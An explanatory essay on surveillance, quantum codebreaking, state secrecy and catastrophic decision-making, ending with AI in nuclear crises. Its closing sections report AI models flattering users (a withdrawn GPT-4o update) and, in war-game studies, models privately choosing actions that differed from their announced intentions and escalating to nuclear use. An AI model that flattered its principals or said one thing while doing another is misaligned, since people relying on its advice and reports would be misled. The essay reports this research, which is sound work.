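Face recognition can have a much lower false-alarm rate than the 1% in the example. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. Officers made 962 arrests. The system does well because matching faces is easier than predicting violence. It compares each face with photographs of people the police already want to find, and an officer can check a match in a minute or two by talking to the person. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, though ten cases are too few to tell how biased the system is.

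The arrest figures do not show how many of the people arrested the police would have found anyway. Accuracy also does not settle who should be on the list, since the same cameras could find strike organisers just as reliably. In February 2024, the Met's cameras mistook Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, for a wanted man, and officers stopped him on his way home. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo took the force to the High Court, arguing that its policy leaves officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for.

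## Quantum computers, secret codebreaking and state secrecy

Governments can use cameras and purchased location data to track where people go, but encryption still hides much of what people write to each other. Police who want to read an encrypted message usually have to seize a phone, hack it or make a company hand over what it holds. Each method can leave evidence that a court or journalist could find. With a large quantum computer, a government could recover some encryption keys from recorded traffic alone, and the people whose messages it read would have no way of noticing.

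### Why quantum computers are fast at only a few things

A qubit's state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. The probability of reading either value is the squared size of its amplitude. Each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so 300 qubits have more amplitudes than the observable universe has atoms. Popular accounts conclude that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. In 2022, Wadhwa and Kop suggested in *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence* that quantum computers might "crack encryptions by brute force almost instantaneously".

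Reading 300 qubits returns only 300 ordinary bits and destroys everything else, so a quantum computer cannot simply try every answer at once and read out the right one. Each possible result has an amplitude, a number that determines how likely it is to be read. If all the amplitudes are equal, the result is no better than a random guess. But amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel each other as waves do, and quantum algorithms use this to remove wrong answers before anyone reads the result. Researchers know how to do this well only for problems with a suitable structure, such as a hidden repeating pattern. Nobody has found a comparable method for most of a ministry's computing.

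Qubits also fail in roughly one operation in a thousand. A bit-flip turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. A phase-flip reverses the sign of an amplitude, which ruins the cancellation. Engineers therefore spread each "logical" qubit, the kind a program uses, over many physical ones. With ordinary bits, a computer can store three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy flips with probability 0.001, the vote is wrong only about three times in a million. But nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring it disturbs it, so a quantum computer repeatedly checks whether groups of qubits still match, without reading their individual values.

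Quantum error correction takes a lot of hardware. The design in Google researcher Craig Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) uses 1,352 physical qubits for each logical qubit in active use and 430 for each one in storage. Extra qubits help only if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold. Above it, they add errors faster than error correction can remove them.

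### Factoring 15 with Shor's algorithm

RSA, one of the most common kinds of encryption, uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public number, but decrypting it requires the primes. In RSA-2048, the public number has up to 617 decimal digits, and no known method lets an ordinary computer factor it in a reasonable time.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, pick a smaller number such as 7 and divide its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7, 4, 13, 1 again, so the pattern has a period of four. Because 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 15 must divide 7⁴ − 1, which equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. But 15 divides neither 48 nor 50, so each must share a smaller factor with 15. The greatest common divisor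 of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5. Some picks, such as 14, don't work, and the user then tries another.

Four remainders are easy to list by hand, but for a 617-digit number the period can have hundreds of digits. The quantum computer finds the period without listing the remainders. For 15, it could put the exponents 0 to 15 into an equal combination and calculate the remainder for all of them together. Suppose it then reads the remainder and gets 7. Only the exponents 1, 5, 9 and 13 give that remainder, so the combination now contains only those four. Reading the exponent at this point would return one of them at random, which would not reveal the gap between them.

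A step called the quantum Fourier transform makes the amplitudes cancel everywhere except at 0, 4, 8 and 12, the multiples of 16/4. Dividing a reading of 4 or 12 by 16 gives 1/4 or 3/4, whose denominator, four, is the period. A reading of 0 is useless, and a reading of 8 gives 1/2 and so the wrong period, two, which a quick check rules out. Half the runs therefore succeed, and the user repeats the calculation until one does.

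A version of the same algorithm breaks Diffie-Hellman key exchange and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect web traffic and encrypted messaging. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) point out that elliptic curves also authenticate software updates and electronic passports. A government that could break this cryptography could therefore forge digital signatures as well as read messages. For example, it might sign spyware so that a phone accepted it as an update from the manufacturer.

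### Why AES-256 survives

RSA and elliptic curves are mostly used to agree on a shared key. Both sides then use that key to encrypt and decrypt the message with a different kind of cipher, usually AES. AES has no known pattern that Shor's algorithm could find, so an attacker would have to search for the key.

Lov Grover published a quantum search algorithm in 1996. It starts with equal amplitudes for every possible key. Each round flips the sign of the correct key's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which makes the correct key's amplitude slightly larger. With N possible keys, a measurement will probably give the correct one after about √N rounds. AES-256 has 2²⁵⁶ keys, so the search takes about 2¹²⁸ rounds, which is why cryptographers say that AES-256 keeps about 128 bits of security. At a billion rounds a second, the search would take around 10²² years,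 and 100 machines would finish only ten times sooner than one. In 1997, Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can search fundamentally faster when the problem has no structure to exploit.

AES does not protect a message whose key was agreed with RSA or elliptic curves, though. An attacker who recorded the whole exchange can use Shor's algorithm on the key agreement, obtain the AES key and decrypt the message.

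### How large a machine it would take

Gidney and Ekerå estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019) that breaking one RSA-2048 key would take 20 million physical qubits. Six years later, Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million by using better arithmetic and denser storage, with the same assumptions about hardware. He saw no way to reduce the number by another factor of ten without changing those assumptions.

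In 2026 other teams assumed different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* assumes chips that link each qubit to many others, some far away. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, by Cain, Xu and colleagues, uses single atoms that lasers can move around so that any two can interact. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, by Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, most of them from the French company Alice & Bob, uses circuits that make bit-flips extremely rare but phase-flips somewhat more common.

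| Estimate for one RSA-2048 key | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, each qubit linked to its neighbours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | A month | Superconducting chips with long-range links |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms |
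| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with almost no bit-flips |

The smallest estimate, from Pappalardo and colleagues, depends on the boldest assumption, that each cat qubit can go about 100 years without a bit-flip. The longest average the company has reported is 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the machine would need about 45,000 qubits if each went about an hour without a bit-flip. Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, a competitor, doubt the Pinnacle design because its wiring would be hard to make and its error correction lacked extensive simulations. Machines that use atoms as qubits are slow, and QuTech's *expert commentary what do new quantum resource estimates mean for encryption* (2026) notes that one with 10,000 atoms would take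 about 100 years to break one RSA-2048 key.

Existing machines are far smaller than any of these. Cain and colleagues cite error-corrected computing on up to 500 atoms, and a separate experiment that held 6,100 atoms in place without computing anything. However, a capable machine could be built from linked modules. Xue and Covey (2026) calculate in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* that splitting the work this way would add only 16% to the running time.

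The running time also limits what a government could do with its first machine. At 3.14 days a key, it could break 116 RSA keys a year. Elliptic-curve keys are easier to break, and Babbush and colleagues estimate about 20 minutes each on fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits, or roughly 26,000 keys a year. Modern web connections create a new key for every session, so breaking one would expose only that session. The machine therefore couldn't read a whole country's messages, even though AI has made reading them affordable once the text is available. It would be far more useful against a few valuable targets, such as a software company's signing key or an old system that relied on one RSA key for years.

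### Traffic stored for later

An intelligence agency can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once it has a powerful enough quantum computer, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The secret rules of America's National Security Agency (NSA), which newspapers published in 2013, let it keep encrypted communications for as long as they might be useful for codebreaking. Nobody outside the agencies knows how much any country has stored. Intercepted messages have proved useful years later before. American codebreakers worked from 1943 until 1980 on Soviet telegrams, many of them sent during the Second World War, and the results helped to expose the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs.

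Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, expressed the problem of when to replace encryption as an inequality. Let x be the years the data must stay secret, y the years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the years until an opponent has a quantum computer that can break it. If x + y > z, some data will become readable while it still needs protection.

Suppose a health ministry's records must stay secret for 25 years, replacing its encryption will take seven years, and a quantum computer able to break the old encryption is ten years away. The secrecy period and the migration time (x + y) total 32 years, far more than 10. An opponent who records a file today can read it in year 10, which is 15 years too early. A file sent under the old encryption at the end of year 7 must stay secret until year 32, so it is exposed for 22 years. Even if the ministry replaced all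 its encryption overnight, records that had already been copied would still be exposed after year 10, because the ministry can't re-encrypt other people's copies. Only files that need no more than three years of secrecy can be sent safely under the old encryption throughout the migration.

Of the three numbers, z is the least certain. Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that IBM aims to reach 100,000 qubits by 2033, but company targets often slip. The inequality also depends on when the first hostile state has a machine, not on when the public hears of it. If that state kept the machine secret for four years, a ministry that had counted on ten years would have had only six.

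### Replacing the encryption

Post-quantum cryptography is encryption that runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist quantum ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for it in August 2024. ML-KEM, the main standard for agreeing on keys, hides the secret in a large set of equations with small random errors added. Researchers know of no efficient way to solve such equations, with or without a quantum computer, but they have not proved that none exists. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, another candidate NIST was considering, in about an hour on a single processor core. Many engineers therefore run old and new methods together, so that an attacker must break both. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend these hybrids for the transition.

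Governments have set broadly similar deadlines for replacing encryption that quantum computers could break. A NIST draft of November 2024 proposed discouraging RSA-2048 and comparable elliptic curves after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. Gidney does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports those dates because he would rather security did not depend on slow progress. The NSA wants new equipment for national security systems to meet its post-quantum requirements from January 2027. Britain has asked organisations to move their most important systems by 2031 and everything by 2035, and the European Union's roadmap sets 2030 for high-risk uses. Australia's signals intelligence agency wants organisations to stop using the old methods by the end of 2030.

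Progress on adopting post-quantum cryptography is uneven. The messaging app Signal added post-quantum protection in 2023, and Apple's iMessage followed in 2024. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, used post-quantum key agreement. These changes reached users through ordinary software updates. Digital signatures are harder to replace because they are built into passports, payment terminals, satellites and industrial equipment that may run for 20 years.

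An activist who uses an up-to-date messaging app may thus be better protected than a hospital or a provincial court. A government that wants to read one citizen's messages can also hack the phone, which is far cheaper than building a quantum computer. For domestic surveillance, a quantum computer's main attraction would be secrecy, because it could decrypt recorded traffic without a warrant that a company might contest or spyware that a researcher might find.

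### Why a government might hide its success

A codebreaking advantage lasts only as long as the targets keep using the broken code. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments during the second half of the twentieth century. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company and had its machines designed so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages. Customers included Iran, Argentina and members of NATO. About 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded in the 1980s came from these machines, according to a CIA history that the *Washington Post*, Germany's ZDF and Switzerland's SRF revealed in February 2020.

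The scheme stayed secret for decades after the Cold War, and others suffered for it. In 1992, Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing of it, and held him for nine months. The company paid for his release and then dismissed him. In 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the scheme since 1993, although the government learned of it only in 2019.

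Dual_EC_DRBG shows how a state can weaken a public standard. In 2006, with the NSA's support, NIST approved it as a method of generating the random numbers from which computers make keys. The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. From a secret number s, it outputs most of the first coordinate of s × Q and takes its next secret number from s × P. Whoever chose the points could have picked them so that P = d × Q for a number d they knew. They could then reconstruct s × Q from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part. Multiplying s × Q by d gives s × P, which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output.

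Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the possibility in 2007, but nobody could prove that anyone knew d. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion, and NIST advised people to stop using the method. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in a widely used security product. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. The network company Juniper also used the method. In 2015 it found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced Q with a different point, presumably to read the traffic. The intruder had exploited the kind of weakness that a government would want for itself.

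A quantum advantage differs from both cases because it is already public knowledge that Shor's algorithm breaks RSA. Keeping a quantum computer secret would reassure people who think they have until 2035 to replace RSA, but it would not hide the weakness. The computer would also be harder to hide than a rigged cipher machine, since it needs unusual equipment and hundreds of specialists whose sudden silence rivals would notice. Secrecy is still possible. Mathematicians at Britain's GCHQ invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, a few years before academics did, and the agency admitted it only in 1997. A hidden lead of a year or two in quantum computing seems more plausible than one of a decade.

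### Who decides what to disclose

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in 2017, to decide whether to report a software flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying. Agencies submit flaws to a board of officials from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments. The board weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how valuable it is for intelligence. The NSA runs the secretariat. In its first public count, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but did not say how many it had kept.

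Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and warned the company only after someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

The process would probably not cover a working quantum computer. Its rules apply to flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known, and RSA's weakness to quantum computers has been public since 1994. The machine would count as a capability, which officials could classify without asking the board. A secret mathematical attack on ML-KEM would fit the definition much better, but the board would face a harder choice than usual, because the remedy would be another migration lasting years rather than a patch. The rules also let the government withhold some flaws from the process,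 for instance because of agreements with foreign partners.

Researchers outside government face a version of the same dilemma. To warn the public without helping attackers, Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits behind their elliptic-curve estimate and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check a claim without seeing the secret behind it. The proof shows that they have a circuit of the stated size that passed 9,000 random tests. Governments could in principle also announce that a key size was no longer safe without revealing how to break it, but an intelligence agency would give up access by doing so.

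### Quantum computing compared with AI

In 2022, Wadhwa and Kop urged governments to regulate quantum computing before it escaped control as AI had, and to protect the research with controls like those placed on technology during the Cold War. The Next Web's *Counterpoint* (2022) replied that AI was the greater danger because anyone with an internet connection could build and use it, while a quantum computer costs millions or billions. The column agreed that some regulation was necessary but rejected Cold War secrecy, arguing that physics is not a military secret.

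The counterpoint has held up better. AI systems now help officials track and detain people, while nobody has documented a comparable harm from a quantum computer. AI has also improved a great deal since 2022, when Wadhwa and Kop called it crude. But the argument from cost is less reassuring if the worry is governments. A high price keeps out criminals and leaves the technology to states and a few large companies, and the secrecy Wadhwa and Kop wanted would make it harder for legislators to learn what those states had built. In a later essay, *How to prevent quantum-A.I. hybrids from taking over the world*, Kop and Wadhwa (2023) put more weight on civil liberties and call for impact assessments and audits of quantum applications throughout their use, in line with democratic values.

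Claims about combining the two technologies go further than the evidence. Futurium's *Quantum Event Horizon*, an essay on a European Commission website, predicts that AI agents will become "quantum-AI agents" within three to five years and proposes an international agency for them, modelled on the one for nuclear energy. This is plausible in the weak sense that an AI agent could send a problem to a quantum computer as it now sends one to a calculator, but that would not make the agent more intelligent. Training a language model means passing huge amounts of text through simple arithmetic, and a quantum computer has no known large advantage at that. Even loading the data could take as long as the time saved. Some promising results in this field have also failed to hold up under closer study. In 2018 Ewin Tang, then a student, found an ordinary algorithm for making recommendations that removed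 the exponential advantage of a well-known quantum one.

AI is helping quantum computing much more clearly than quantum computing is helping AI. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for a better way of running Shor's algorithm. Toffoli gates account for most of the computing resources the algorithm needs. Gidney's version uses about 6.5 billion of them on roughly 1,400 logical qubits, while the new one uses about 0.98 billion on 2,433. This is a better tradeoff overall, but the shorter calculation needs a larger machine. The result suggests that z, the time until a quantum computer can break current encryption, could shrink through software alone, without any visible new hardware.

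Despite common claims, no public evidence suggests that quantum sensors could search an ocean for submarines, though they may help to watch a narrow strait. If they could search an ocean, a state might hope to destroy an enemy's missile submarines in a first strike. Chinese researchers have reported promising tests of sensitive magnetic detectors carried by drones. But a submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive detects it only ten times as far away. Magnetic noise from waves, rocks and the Earth's own changing field then drowns out the signal, and a better sensor also picks up more of that noise. Detecting submarines by their gravity is even less promising, because a submerged submarine weighs about the same as the water it displaces and barely changes the total mass.

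### State shareholders and export controls

Governments have begun to buy into the companies that build quantum computers. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give nine firms about $2 billion and take a non-controlling stake in each, according to FedScoop's *Commerce announces $2 billion in quantum computing incentives for nine companies*. IBM was to receive half the money, for a quantum chip factory. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries offered about 1% of its shares for $375 million, while D-Wave said its entire $100 million would come in exchange for equity (Jacobs, *The US government is spending $2 billion on quantum computing*). On 8 September the department signed final awards worth up to $775 million with GlobalFoundries, Rigetti, D-Wave, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum (Hsiao, 2026, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*).

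Spreading the money across competing designs makes sense when nobody knows which will work. Taxpayers also get part of any profit. The government's shares alone would not let officials direct the research, but they create the same conflict of interest as a stake in an AI company.

Other states have gone in the same direction. Australia's federal and Queensland governments promised PsiQuantum A$940 million in 2024, partly as an investment in its shares. France's public investment bank has invested in Alice & Bob. In China, Alibaba and Baidu gave up their quantum laboratories and donated the equipment to a university and a state-backed institute, and the state-owned operator China Telecom bought control of the quantum communications firm QuantumCTek. A Chinese breakthrough is now more likely to come from an institution that answers to the state.

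Export controls on quantum computers came in before the shareholdings. Since September 2024, American companies have needed a licence to export machines with at least 34 working qubits and very low error rates, along with some of the refrigeration equipment they need. Britain, France and Canada had already adopted the same threshold, and none of these governments published the analysis behind it. The European Union added quantum computers to its common control list in November 2025. American investors have been banned from funding Chinese quantum computing since January 2025, and that March the Commerce Department blacklisted more Chinese organisations, partly over quantum technology. The case for controlling quantum computers is stronger than the case for controlling access to AI models, because customs officers can stop a physical machine. But export controls can also separate researchers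 who would otherwise notice one another's progress.

The US government could also keep a breakthrough secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it forbid patent applicants from publishing their inventions. More than 5,000 such orders are in force. If a company found a way to break RSA with far fewer resources and tried to patent it, officials could bar the company from disclosing the method and use it themselves, while hospitals, courts and foreign ministries, unaware of it, kept planning for 2035.

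## How unchecked command and secrecy turn mistakes into disasters

Secrecy can mislead the rulers who impose it as well as their enemies. Officials who hide a codebreaking machine still know it exists, but where subordinates cannot safely report bad news, rulers stop hearing it and can cause a catastrophe without meaning to. Typically, someone makes a false report or a bad judgement that nobody can contradict. A leader acts on it quickly, and the policy continues long after it has begun to kill people.

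### Falsified harvests in China

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years, and moved hundreds of millions of peasants into communes. Officials who reported huge harvests won praise, so officials in neighbouring areas reported even larger ones. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes that year, but its statisticians later put the figure at about 200 million.

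The state set each area's grain quota based on its expected harvest. Suppose the plan leaves each person 220 kg of grain a year and takes the rest. A fertile county is expected to grow 400 kg per person, so its quota is 180 kg per person. A poor county is expected to grow 250 kg, so its quota is 30 kg. If both harvests fall by a fifth, the fertile county grows 320 kg and keeps 140 kg, while the poor county grows 200 kg and keeps 170 kg, so the people with better land end up hungrier. If the fertile county's officials had boasted that they would grow 500 kg, the quota would have been 280 kg, leaving each person only 40 kg of the 320 kg harvest.

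In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found that regions that grew more food per person had higher death rates, but only in the famine years. They estimate that in 1959 the country produced almost three times as much food as its people needed to survive. They blame a procurement policy that took larger shares from productive regions and could not adjust to the actual harvest. Even with honest officials, this policy would have caused deaths if planners could not revise the quotas in time. False reports made the quotas worse, and fear kept people from correcting them.

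Some leaders did know what was happening. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao privately about the inflated figures. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng and dismissed him. The party then labelled more than three million people "right opportunists", and officials who had started to report honestly went back to boasting. The 1959 harvest was about 15% smaller than the one before, but the state collected more grain from it and exported over 4 million tonnes. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan province, local leaders took missing grain as proof that peasants were hiding it. Militias blocked the roads, and post offices held back letters that described the deaths. About a million of Xinyang's eight million people died.

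Estimates of the famine's total death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million, according to Meng and colleagues. The range is wide partly because few places kept reliable records and researchers have to guess how many people would have died without the famine. The leadership began to reverse its policies only in late 1960.

The famine involved no advanced technology, and AI might have prevented part of it. Governments can now check harvest claims against satellite images, which would make it harder for officials to invent 175 million tonnes of grain. But Mao received an accurate warning in July 1959 and punished the man who sent it. Better measurement would have saved people only if someone had been free to act on it. The economist Amartya Sen developed this point into a general theory of famine and democracy.

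### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In 1979 the Soviet Union was secretly producing anthrax for weapons at Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, although it had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had banned such work since 1975. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent in early April without replacing it, and the machines then ran for several hours. Spores drifted over a ceramics factory and nearby homes. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the accident to a miscommunication about the filter. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* notes that the vent may have released only a few milligrams of spores.

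Officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet reports listed 66 deaths, while another count has 68 deaths among 77 confirmed cases. Witnesses put the toll at about 105, and one article put it as high as a thousand. Nobody can determine the true number because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

Secrecy made the response to the leak worse, although it did not cause the leak, which could have happened in an open laboratory. Inhaled anthrax often kills within days of the first symptoms, but antibiotics can protect people who have breathed in spores and are still well. After someone posted anthrax to American offices in 2001, health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for 60 days. In Sverdlovsk, doctors who had not been told of the leak had to identify the disease from autopsies. The authorities eventually vaccinated tens of thousands of residents, but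 people went on dying for six weeks.

The official story lasted 13 years. Several Western scientists, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, had found the explanation about meat plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had led the regional Communist Party at the time of the accident, admitted that the military was responsible. Two pathologists had kept notes and tissue samples hidden from the KGB. In 1994 Meselson's team reported that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19 on the same day.

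Elected governments also hide accidents. After a fire at Britain's Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full inquiry report secret, and it came out only 30 years later. However, officials did tell the public about the fire, and they destroyed contaminated milk from nearby farms.

The death toll at Sverdlovsk is no guide to how many people an AI accident might kill. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the outbreak ended by itself, whereas people can copy a stolen or faulty AI model indefinitely. One leak also cannot show how often secret programmes fail. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events* calls Sverdlovsk the only well-documented accident in a state's biological weapons programme since 1975, but considers it nearly certain that there were others. The closest parallel in AI would be a classified programme whose engineers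 found a dangerous flaw but could not legally warn other laboratories that used the same method.

### A training tape and the president's authority

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at America's air defence headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. Fighters took off, and so did the president's command plane for nuclear war, without him on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and concluded within about six minutes that it was a false alarm. Someone had fed a training exercise into the live warning computers.

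The military later moved such tests to a separate site. Even so, a Senate report counted 147 false alarms serious enough for officers to evaluate in the 18 months to June 1980.

If the officers had believed the screens, the decision would have passed to the US president, who has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). During a suspected attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the defence secretary and other officials. The president can ask for advice, but military leaders must then transmit and carry out the order, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The president needs no approval from Congress, even to use nuclear weapons first. In a poll cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with this.

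A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States. Once the military had detected it, assessed it and alerted the president, he or she might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but an order to retaliate against an apparent attack would look lawful, and they would have almost no time to argue. The armed forces use pairs of officers so that nobody lower down can launch a weapon alone, but no such rule applies to the president.

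No president took part in the 1979 incident, and it killed nobody. It is also evidence that the checks worked, because the officers could compare the screens with sensors that the training tape had not affected. That comparison is the part most relevant to AI, because if one AI system combined all the sensor data into a single assessment, officers might lose the independent evidence that let them catch the mistake.

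### Small risks over many years

The risk of disaster recurs every year, although a false alarm that ends safely can make a system look reliable. If the yearly chance of disaster is p, the chance of avoiding one for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 5%.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next, but governments can learn from accidents. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance of disaster over 50 years falls from 39% to about 18%. Secrecy can keep the risk high because fewer people learn from a secret accident.

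The risk also grows with the number of countries. Suppose each of the nine nuclear-armed states has a 0.1% chance a year of starting a nuclear war by mistake, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within 50 years is about 36%.

Nobody knows the yearly chance that a nuclear weapon will be used in war, and the 81 years since the last use are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the yearly chance had been 5%, the probability of going that long without nuclear use would have been less than 2%, so the risk was probably lower. But that probability would have been 44% at a yearly chance of 1%, and 92% at 0.1%. The record fits both of these rates reasonably well, although the chance of disaster over the next 50 years is about eight times as high at 1% as at 0.1%.

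### Faster decisions and agreeable advisers

AI could affect each part of this chain. It can analyse sensor data in seconds, which might give a president more minutes to think, but commanders might use the saved time to act sooner. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials discuss whether better decision support would lower nuclear risk or make escalation faster and harder to understand. It could do either, depending on whether the procedure still requires a pause.

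A leader who relies on AI models for advice may also hear less disagreement. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. Mao's officials similarly learned that agreement was rewarded, though they also risked punishment for disagreeing. A good human adviser can insist on being heard, or resign and tell the public why. A developer could train a model to disagree more, but the leader's staff could buy a more agreeable one instead.

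When machines on both sides react to each other, events can move too fast for people to control. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones share index down by almost 1,000 points in minutes. Software at a futures exchange then paused trading there for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Two hostile armies would have no shared authority to impose such a pause.

Some leaders might even want to give up control. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz describe an experiment on automated nuclear threats in an analysis for the website War on the Rocks, which the Bulgarian news site Fakti relayed. They gave more than 100 British MPs and over 1,000 members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO with a nuclear strike. Some read that Russian leaders would decide whether to strike, and others that an automated system would strike if it detected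 NATO intervening. With the automated threat, members of the public were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and MPs were about 9% more likely to support backing down. The effect was moderate, and many people did not change their minds, but it gives a reckless leader a reason to automate the decision to strike, or to pretend to.

Rivalry between states adds to the pressure to act quickly. Suppose a state has one serious false alarm a year, and its officers catch 999 out of 1,000. The risk of missing one is then 0.1% a year, or about 5% over 50 years. If a rival deploys faster weapons and the officers have less time to check, they might catch only 990 out of 1,000. They would still look extremely reliable, but the risk over 50 years would rise to 39%. The rival faces the same choice, so each state may accept a higher risk of error to avoid being slower than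 the other.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI models handle crises by having them play national leaders. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash command two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose choice it had changed.

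The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic strike, which could destroy a country. Nuclear actions made the opponent reduce its aggression only 25% of the time. No model made any of the concessions available, which ranged from minor ones to surrender.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It was restrained in games without one, crossing the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of them, and lost every time. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75% of them. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

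Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", and several features probably encouraged escalation. The games had winners and losers, and no player had to live with the consequences of a war. The instructions made one leader a risk-taker. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the deadlines' apparent effect. No people played the same games for comparison. Payne cites an earlier US–China war game by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts. The three models Payne tested are now out of date, and newer ones may behave differently.

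A much larger test found less violence. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and had them choose from a fixed list of options. Each question was asked five times, with variations in the wording and the country the model advised, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that involved threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The models rarely chose actual use. Gemini did so most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

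The gap between 1.9% and Payne's 95% is partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games. Those games averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from the models, the rules and the way each side's moves provoked the other.

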